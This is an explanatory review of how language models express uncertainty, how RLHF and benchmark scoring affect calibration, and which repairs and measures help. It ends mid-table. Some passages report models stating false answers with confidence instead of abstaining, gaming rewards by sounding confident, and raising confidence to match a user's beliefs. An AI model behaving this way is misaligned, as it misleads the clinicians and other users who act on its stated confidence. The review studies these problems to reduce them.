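# Alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback for handling uncertainty in high-stakes language-model decisions

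## What does a high-stakes user need from a model that may be wrong?

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare diagnosis, legal analysis and transport among the fields that have adopted large language models. A confident error in any of these fields can do serious harm. Developers commonly train the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. But a preferred answer doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, or advice on what to do if it is.

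Researchers have proposed several ways to handle uncertainty in high-stakes decisions: measuring a model's uncertainty, training it to withhold doubtful answers, providing statistical guarantees, using cautious decision rules, adding separate safety checkers, and handing decisions to a person. Some would replace part of RLHF, and many can run alongside it. Which ones help a given user depends on what is uncertain and how much harm an error would cause.

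### How a model produces an answer

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the answer's exact wording. "Give 5 mg" and "The dose is 5 mg" make the same claim but each have their own probability, and neither probability is the chance that 5 mg is the correct dose.

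A model's probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the developer fits the model to a very large body of text. Grammar, spelling and polite phrasing recur throughout that text, so the model learns them well, but a fact that appears in only one obituary offers no pattern to learn. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, a freshly pretrained model gets arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text, even if that text has no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, one should expect the model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time, in sentences that read as smoothly as the true ones.

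Later training reduces such errors but has not eliminated them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model's wording changes only a little when its answer is less reliable. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), asking each question once in full and once with a key reference removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% of answers without one, so a hedge does signal a higher risk of error, but answers without one are still often wrong. The models were instructed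 to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have reduced hedging, and they are not the largest available, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

### What can be uncertain

"Model uncertainty" covers three doubts that call for different responses: whether the answer is right, which probabilities to trust, and what the user wants.

An answer can be uncertain because knowledge is missing (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates chance with a fair coin, for which no amount of further data improves on a 50% forecast of heads. By contrast, a model may lack a drug's licensed maximum dose, but a reference book has it. Epistemic uncertainty justifies a search, another test or a call to a specialist, whereas with aleatoric uncertainty the user can only choose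 an action that will be tolerable either way. A reported 50% looks the same in both cases, and many medical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Even *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which tries to measure only the epistemic part, acknowledges that fully separating the two is difficult.

Doubt about which probabilities to trust arises one level up. Suppose that 7 of 10 past patients with some finding turned out to have a disease, and that at a bigger hospital 700 of 1,000 did. Both records give 70%. The lecture notes by Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, include a formula for how far such a share may lie from the truth. For a yes-or-no outcome and n independent past cases, the true probability lies within

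r = √[(2 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

of the observed share, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% assurance (δ = 0.05), r comes to about 0.47 with ten patients and 0.047 with a thousand. The thousand patients therefore support a range from 65% to 75%, and the ten support anything from 23% to 100%. The formula is a cautious one, and sharper ones exist, but no formula will make ten patients say much.

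Simeone reasonably counts this as epistemic uncertainty too, because more cases would shrink it. It deserves separate attention because it changes how one should act. A user who calculates an action's average outcome from the 70% alone will be too optimistic about half the time. The remedy is to keep the whole range of credible probabilities (a "credal set") and plan for the least favorable one. The problem is worse with a language model than in the hospital example, because the user usually cannot see how many cases the figure is based on.

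A model may be unsure what the user wants because the question omits a necessary detail, as in Liu and colleagues' example, "What is the capital of this country?" They class this doubt as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it, but the label fits badly, since a single question to the user often would. Sadi and colleagues tested whether models ask for the missing detail, using shortened questions that referred, for instance, to "this chief" where the full version named Geronimo. The models asked for the detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions and answered the rest. When they answered, their error rate was 39.1% on the full questions and 52.0% on the shortened ones, and only 5.7% of their answers to shortened questions stated an assumption or noted the gap. A dosing question that omits the patient's age could lead to the same failure. A model may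 also be unsure of the user's goals, since two patients with the same illness may weigh a longer life against side effects differently.

### Calibration and its limits

A stated confidence is useful only if it matches what happens. The standard definition of this match, called calibration, comes from weather forecasting. As the statistician Dawid formulated it in 1982, it should rain on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and so on for other confidence levels.

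Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Take 100 answers. A model gives 50 of them with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, which is 80%. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence and gets 35 right, which is 70%. Both gaps are 10 points, so

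ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

If all 100 answers go into one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. The model's overconfidence on half the answers cancels its underconfidence on the other half. Simeone notes more generally that ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins, and that no choice both averages out the noise and shows where the errors are.

ECE also measures a model's calibration on a particular task, and is a poor guide to its calibration on others. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to state their confidence on several sets of questions. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the larger models had an ECE near zero. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options, the twelve models' ECE ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital that checked calibration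 on exam questions would have learned little about calibration on open ones. *BAS* also argues that ECE barely registers rare errors made with extreme confidence, which high-stakes users fear most.

Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help a user find its errors. Suppose two models give the same answers in 100 cases, and 80 of the answers are right. Model A attaches 80% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 20 errors from the right answers. Model B attaches 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% confidence to the other 20, of which 4 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 16 of the 20 errors are in the low-confidence group, so the user knows which answers to check first. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones ranking or discrimination.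 They measure it separately from calibration, usually with AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted reached 0.56.

### When answering pays

How much confidence is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right answer earn 1, abstention (declining to answer) earn 0, and a wrong answer cost λ, the error penalty. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

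p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Answering pays when this is at least zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) ≥ λ, and so

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

Kalai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both build their scoring on this rule. The penalty has a plain reading, too: λ is the number of right answers that one wrong answer wipes out. Applied to the 100 cases above, the rule gives these totals:

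| Error penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Total score, model A | Total score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 72 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 64 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 40 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, as in ordinary accuracy tests, guessing is always worthwhile and the two models score the same. At a penalty of 9, model A should not answer any questions, while model B can still answer 80, getting 4 wrong. At a penalty of 99, which is not excessive for a mistake that could kill, even 95% confidence is too low, so neither model should answer.

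Actual models fall well short of this rule. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and stated the scoring in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The researchers used default settings and did not intend to rank the models, all of which now have successors.

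The rule rests on assumptions that often fail in critical settings. It requires p to be calibrated. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, then at λ = 9 each answer loses a full point on average, even though the reported confidence is above the threshold. The rule also assigns no penalty to abstaining, although failing to answer in an emergency has consequences. If abstaining carries a penalty of c, the threshold falls to (λ − c)/(1 + λ), which is 80% when λ = 9 and c = 1. Finally, the rule penalises every error equally. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating a lift's capacity is worse than a slip in a student's revision notes, and the severity of errors varies even more within medicine. When errors differ in severity and the user has several actions to choose from, a single threshold is not enough and the user needs a fuller decision rule.

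### Five requirements

People who rely on a model in critical work may reasonably ask for any of five things, and a technique that provides one may not help with another.

1. An honest probability. The stated confidence should be calibrated, and it should also separate strong answers from weak ones, as model B's does. People do act on such numbers. In a preliminary study with 181 participants, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) found that people sitting a multiple-choice exam with a model's help used its confidence scores to decide when to follow it. A misleading score can therefore do damage of its own.

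2. A limit on the error rate. A hospital might require that no more than 2% of the answers it receives are wrong. This is a promise about a long run of cases and leaves open which ones fail. It means something only next to the answer rate, the share of questions that the model answers at all, because a model that always abstains makes no errors.

3. A floor under bad outcomes. Here the user fixes a small probability, say 5%, and asks for the action whose result will stay above the highest possible level in the other 95% of cases. Financiers know that level as value-at-risk. It leaves open how bad the remaining 5% are: two investments may both promise a loss of no more than €10,000 in 95 cases out of 100, and in the other five one may lose €12,000 and the other everything. Simeone therefore adds a second measure, the average result within that worst 5%.

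4. A limit on the chance of breaking a stated constraint. This turns the previous requirement round. The user draws the line (never exceed the maximum dose, never disclose a privileged document) and asks how probable it is that the system will cross it. No gain elsewhere buys permission to go over.

5. Timely hand-over of doubtful cases. Passing a case to a person or to another system, which researchers call deferral, has to happen while there is still time to act. A warning that reaches the doctor after the patient has swallowed the tablet does not count. The measure of success is the quality of the final decision, including whatever the person then gets wrong.

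Calibrated probabilities can help limit how often a model is wrong. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, at most 10% of its answers will be wrong in the long run, provided it stays calibrated on the cases it actually receives. Calibration does not limit how serious those errors are, since they could be misspelt names or fatal doses.

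## What does training on human feedback do to a model's uncertainty?

A rule such as "answer only at 90% confidence" works only if the model is calibrated after training, and no step of RLHF checks this. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much RLHF harms calibration, partly because they measured different kinds of confidence and partly because other stages of training also harm it.

### From preferences to a reward

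Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on example requests with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. RLHF usually follows and has three steps.

First, the developers collect preference pairs. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.

Second, they fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward R. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater will choose response A over response B:

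P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity it maximises is

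average reward − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that the reward model overrates, and β sets its strength.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward with β × ln(new probability / old probability), so most of what follows applies to both methods.

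### What the reward leaves out

If 70 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every rater was torn and leaned towards A, or if 70 laypeople were sure of A and 30 doctors were sure of B. It would also be the same for 7 raters out of 10. The reward model therefore doesn't record who disagreed or how much evidence there was.

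The third step can then exaggerate the majority's view. If training reached the exact maximum of the formula above, the odds of A against B would be

new odds = old odds × e^((R_A − R_B)/β).

If the model starts with even odds, β = 1 gives new odds of 7 to 3, matching the raters' votes, and β = 0.1 gives about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact maximum but moves the odds in the same direction. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the result "preference collapse", meaning that the model favors one response more strongly than people did. This is harmless when the responses are two ways of saying hello, but the researchers argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

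The objective also doesn't reward accurate statements of doubt. The reward model scores "I'm 60% sure" by predicting how people would judge it. If confident wording raises the score even slightly regardless of the facts, the model can gain reward by sounding confident on every question, including those it gets wrong. Preference data do little to prevent this because they seldom include prompts that ask for a confidence score or responses that give one, as Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*.

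### Does RLHF make models overconfident?

The best-known early evidence is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), which compare the model's confidence with its accuracy before and after post-training (all training that follows pretraining). The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was noticeably worse. But because the plots show only the start and end of post-training, they can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning.

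*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also found that RLHF damaged calibration. The pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but after RLHF the probabilities looked far too extreme. Changing one setting, the temperature T, to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three separate evaluations. This adjustment raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. On a question with two options, T = 2.5 changes 90% to 71% and 99% to 86%.

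This suggests that RLHF had mostly made the model's confidence more extreme and left the underlying information intact. But this was a quick experiment on one training recipe, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature adjustment could undo. Adjusting the temperature also never changes which option is most probable. On two-option questions, it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence either, so it can correct the probabilities without making errors easier to find.

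In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning separately, using LLaMA-7B. They tested calibration on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, especially with Alpaca, a dataset generated by another language model, and the harm usually grew with further passes through the data. They then ran PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the Alpaca-trained model for three passes and found no significant further harm.

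Two features of the study weaken that result as evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration. GPT-4 ranked the responses, so the training used no human feedback. The researchers also ran PPO with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Their own instruction-tuning tests had shown that LoRA limits calibration damage. Still, the study gives good reason not to attribute every calibration problem that arises after pretraining to RLHF.

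Whether tuning appears to worsen calibration also depends on how calibration is measured. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell after tuning for some combinations of model and task, such as Llama-3-8B on humanities questions. But when they read confidence from the option letters and used a stricter measure that checks the probability of every option, calibration error rose for every model on every task. OLMo-7B generally suffered most and Qwen2-72B least, which Oh and Hwang put down to differences in the developers' training data and algorithms.

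The results above concern probabilities inside the model, but most users see only the text, including any verbalized confidence (a probability of being right that the model states in its output). Leng and colleagues found that reward models were biased toward high verbalized confidence. They took responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and appended random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high and from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses were identical except for the confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the one with high confidence above the other, even when the response was bad. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models rated the worse one higher much more often than they had without the confidence scores.

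A bias in the reward model does not necessarily do much harm in training, and the team's results are less clear-cut than its summary, which describes a loss of calibration under standard PPO. For Mistral-7B answering directly, expected calibration error (ECE) rose on five of six tasks, but never by more than 0.02. For Llama3-8B, it fell on four of six. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173, but its accuracy rose by more, from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have risen slightly, from about 93% to 94%, and ECE fell only because accuracy improved.

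Xiao and colleagues report expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.14 and 0.20 for four models after preference training, but they deliberately chose models with poor calibration. Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B showed decent calibration in their tests. The reported range is therefore useful as an example of how poor calibration can get, but it is weak evidence about the typical model.

Evidence on the newest commercial models is scarce. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they don't claim the review is complete. They also describe two effects that a plot of exam answers would miss. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than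 in the same answer from a user, and RLHF can lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model might repeat it with more confidence than she had.

Post-training often harms calibration, but RLHF's share of the harm depends on the training recipe. The best evidence of a fault specific to reward models is their bias towards answers that state high confidence. If a hospital knows that a developer used RLHF, it can infer very little from that about how far to trust a particular model when it states 90% confidence.

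### Why models guess even without RLHF

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of confident errors that starts with pretraining and doesn't depend on human raters. Suppose a pretrained model were used to judge whether statements are valid, given an even mix of true statements and random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge. If it misjudges 10% of statements, at least around 20% of what it generates will be wrong. The bound assumes that there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and that the model fits the overall distribution of its training text reasonably well.

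Because of that second assumption, the bound doesn't apply to a model that always abstains, since such a model imitates human text very poorly. Post-training could therefore remove many errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so enough because developers want good results on ordinary accuracy tests, which penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know".

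If a test counts only correct answers, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 30 scores 70. An otherwise identical model that guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right scores 76, even though it gives 24 false answers and the first model gives none. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the model that guesses.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), that mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The one exception it names, WildBench, grades real user conversations on a ten-point scale, but under its rubric "I don't know" would probably score lower than a fair response with minor fabrications.

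This incentive extends well beyond RLHF to any decision a developer makes by comparing test scores, including the choice of training data. It can also become the training objective. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this scheme abstaining never scores higher than guessing, so a developer who replaced human raters with an automatic checker would remove the raters' preference for confident prose but introduce the exam's incentive to guess. Human raters could in principle do better by preferring an honest "I don't know" to a false answer, but only if they can tell that the answer is false.

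The argument establishes the direction of the incentive, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from it. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They propose changing how the main tests are scored, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination (confident, plausible falsehoods) would achieve little while the leaderboards that developers care about still reward guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also propose that every leaderboard report a calibration score beside accuracy, which requires only a confidence figure for each answer that the test already scores.

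### Repairs that keep RLHF

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the bias in the reward model itself. Their first method, PPO-M, makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of both the chosen and the rejected response in each preference pair. It then trains an existing reward model to score the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one for the chosen response, and below it for the rejected response. Ordinary PPO follows.

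Their second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It strips the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) from the response, obtains a reward r for what remains, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The training reward becomes

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

If the average is 0, a good response with r = 1 receives 1.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 when it states 10%. A poor response with r = −1 receives −1.8 at 90% and −0.2 at 10%. Higher stated confidence now raises the reward for good responses and lowers it for poor ones.

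For Llama3-8B answering directly, the repairs lowered ECE most on the easier tasks:

| Task | Accuracy after standard PPO | ECE, standard PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 91% | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76% | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Professional knowledge | 50% | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 11% | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

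Conversational quality stayed about the same. On MT-Bench, which scores dialogue out of 10, standard PPO reached 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. But PPO-M and PPO-C were still severely overconfident on tasks where they were usually wrong, which is where a warning matters most. Their confidence also did little to distinguish correct answers from errors. On professional knowledge, AUROC was 0.49 for both standard PPO and PPO-M, and 0.53 for PPO-C, where 0.5 is chance.

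The formula for PPO-C helps explain why. The added term is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy is to state 100% when a response seems likely to beat the average and 0% when it doesn't, but never 70%, even when that would be accurate. Both methods also measure quality with preference data, which saves the cost of collecting correct answers, but a response that people liked may still be false.

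Applying the same confidence pairs to DPO sometimes worked better. For direct answers, Mistral-7B's ECE on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Some of this drop came from more training, since ordinary DPO on the additional data lowered ECE to 0.212.

Xiao and colleagues instead repair the finished model, arguing that many users cannot access earlier versions. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains it further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, drawn from general, medical and science sets. This greatly reduces confidence in wrong options and slightly raises it in right ones. They compared it with temperature scaling, which fits one temperature per model on a validation set. The table gives ECE first on new questions from the same sets, then on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in the fine-tuning.

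| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning does better than temperature scaling on familiar questions. It also helps on the unfamiliar test, but there temperature scaling, which takes much less compute, does as well or better for two of the four models. Temperature scaling also does better for all four models on familiar questions when the check covers the probabilities of every option instead of only the chosen one. For a user who can read the model's probabilities and has a few hundred labeled examples, temperature scaling is the obvious method to try first.

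In Xiao and colleagues' theory, a model can be perfectly calibrated only up to some level of accuracy, beyond which the two goals conflict. A variant that also trains on the wording of the questions, and adds a penalty for calibration error, raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points on familiar questions and by 2 to 8 on ARC-Challenge, with ECE between 0.05 and 0.10 on the familiar ones. When they trained on the calibration penalty alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, which made it almost perfectly calibrated but right only 25% of the time. All of these results come from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers leave free-form answers, which most doctors and lawyers ask for, to future work.

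### Additions and replacements

These repairs all keep preference training. PPO-M and PPO-C alter the reward, while temperature scaling and calibration-aware fine-tuning are applied afterwards. Most techniques that people call alternatives to RLHF keep preference training too. Reward ensembles (several reward models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty) and safety-constrained RLHF still learn from people's judgments. Other methods change the training reward to favor accurate stated confidence or abstention. Statistical guarantees, separate checkers and hand-over to a person work on a model's outputs, however its developer trained it.

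Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes closer to replacing RLHF, but only for tasks that a program can mark, such as a dose calculation with a known answer. Advice on whether a frail patient should have surgery is harder for a program to mark, so developers still need some form of human judgment there. A hospital that buys a finished model doesn't choose how it was trained, but it can measure the model's uncertainty on its own cases and decide what to do when that uncertainty is high.

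## How can a model's uncertainty be measured?

Researchers have built dozens of measures of a model's uncertainty. They fall into five families, which differ in how much access to the model and how much extra computation they require.

| Family | What the user needs | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities, which some providers withhold | Almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | The text of one answer | Almost none |
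| Agreement among repeated samples | The text of several answers | Often 5 to 25 more answers per question, plus comparisons between them |
| Ensembles and Bayesian methods | Usually the model's parameters | Training or fitting several versions, then running each one |
| Classifiers on internal activations | The activations and a set of example questions | One round of training, then almost none |

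### Token probabilities

The probability of an exact wording shrinks with every token, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. The usual correction is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence, which is P^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens with total probability P. An answer of twenty tokens at 90% each then scores 90%, even though its total probability is only 12%.

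Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's low confidence in an important token. If a twenty-token answer includes a dose to which the model gave 30%, and every other token had 99%, the geometric mean is still 93%. A variant called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022, avoids this by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and using the probability it assigns to "True".

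If the provider withholds its model's probabilities, a user can run the answer through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the first model's.

### Verbalized confidence

Any chatbot user can measure a model's uncertainty by asking for its confidence as a percentage, or by asking it to hedge when in doubt and then converting the hedges into numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with token probabilities on 80 models available in spring 2025. It tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. One prompt asked for a short analysis, an answer,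 wording that conveyed any doubt, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read each response with the score removed and rated how confident the wording sounded.

Wording performed best on average, beating the next-best method by roughly 10% on both expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Results for individual models are less uniform. Each cell below gives ECE (lower is better), then AUROC (higher is better).

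| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Wording | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.166 / 0.748 | 0.074 / 0.684 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 / 0.755 | 0.118 / 0.747 | not available |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.081 / 0.790 | 0.097 / 0.774 | 0.164 / 0.703 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.361 / 0.599 | 0.334 / 0.755 | 0.366 / 0.539 |
| Gemma 2B | 15% | 0.767 / 0.504 | 0.457 / 0.683 | 0.745 / 0.535 |

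Much of wording's advantage over stated numbers seems to come from weak models. Small models often ignored the instructions or didn't hedge. Tao and colleagues found that the judge tended to give such responses low confidence, and many of them were wrong, so the score partly reflected a failure to follow instructions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, the stated number ranked answers slightly better than the wording did.

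The researchers also discarded 17% of responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence score. They checked the judge only on artificial sentences such as "Laura believes it is highly likely that their boss owns a blue car." Wang and Zhang (2026) later found the reverse ranking in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, with hedging the weakest of four verbal methods on questions with open answers. They converted each phrase to a number with a fixed mapping, which may explain part of the difference. A user who relies on hedges should check how well the chosen scoring method works before trusting either study's ranking.

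Tao and colleagues' results also complicate the case against post-training. The post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their pretrained versions on all three measures, the opposite of what OpenAI's plots showed for GPT-4. Average AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology, so a law firm should expect the same model's uncertainty scores to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than a hospital would.

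### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that has learned a fact well should give the same answer each time, while a guess will often change with the random choice of tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names KRAS G12D. The paper calls such errors confabulations, meaning fluent claims that are wrong and that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

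Their measure, semantic entropy, which three of the four researchers had introduced in a 2023 paper, works as follows.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. They also drew one at temperature 0.1, which favors the most probable tokens, and treated it as the model's actual answer.
2. Group the samples by meaning. The first sample starts a group. Compare each later sample with the first member of every existing group, using a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. If both implications hold, the sample joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
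3. Give each group a probability pᵢ by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling so that the groups total 1. Without access to token probabilities, use each group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy, SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
5. Flag or withhold the answer if the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose ten answers to a dosing question split into six that mean 5 mg, three that mean 10 mg and one that means 50 mg. Using shares of the samples,

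SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. The grouping matters because "Give 5 mg" and "The dose is 5 mg" would otherwise count as disagreement.

Entropy is calculated from all the sampled answers to a question, so it is the same whichever answer the user receives. It is 0.90 whether the model recommends 5 mg or 50 mg, although 60% of the samples support 5 mg and only 10% support 50 mg. Methods such as SelfCheckGPT therefore compare the answer the user receives with the samples.

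Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, life sciences and simple arithmetic. It reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all now old. To provoke more errors, the researchers withheld the source passages that came with some questions.

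Later methods have modestly improved on semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang compared eleven sampling methods on three sets of open questions, using two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Semantic entropy came second to last, with an average AUROC of 0.761, while SelfCheckGPT led with 0.783. Drawing only five samples may have lowered semantic entropy's score, because entropy computed from the share of samples in each group can then take only seven values. Two close competitors, Deg and EigV, grade how far each pair of answers agrees instead of sorting answers into groups. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that these two were the best overall of 21 methods across trivia, arithmetic and programming.

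Combining samples with stated confidence made a bigger difference. Wang and Zhang asked each model to state its confidence in each of five sampled answers, averaged the confidence within each group of equivalent answers, and chose the group with the highest average. The table gives averages over the four models and three sets of questions.

| What the model provides | AUROC, asked once | AUROC, five samples | ECE, asked once | ECE, five samples |
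|---|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Several candidate answers with percentages that total 100 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
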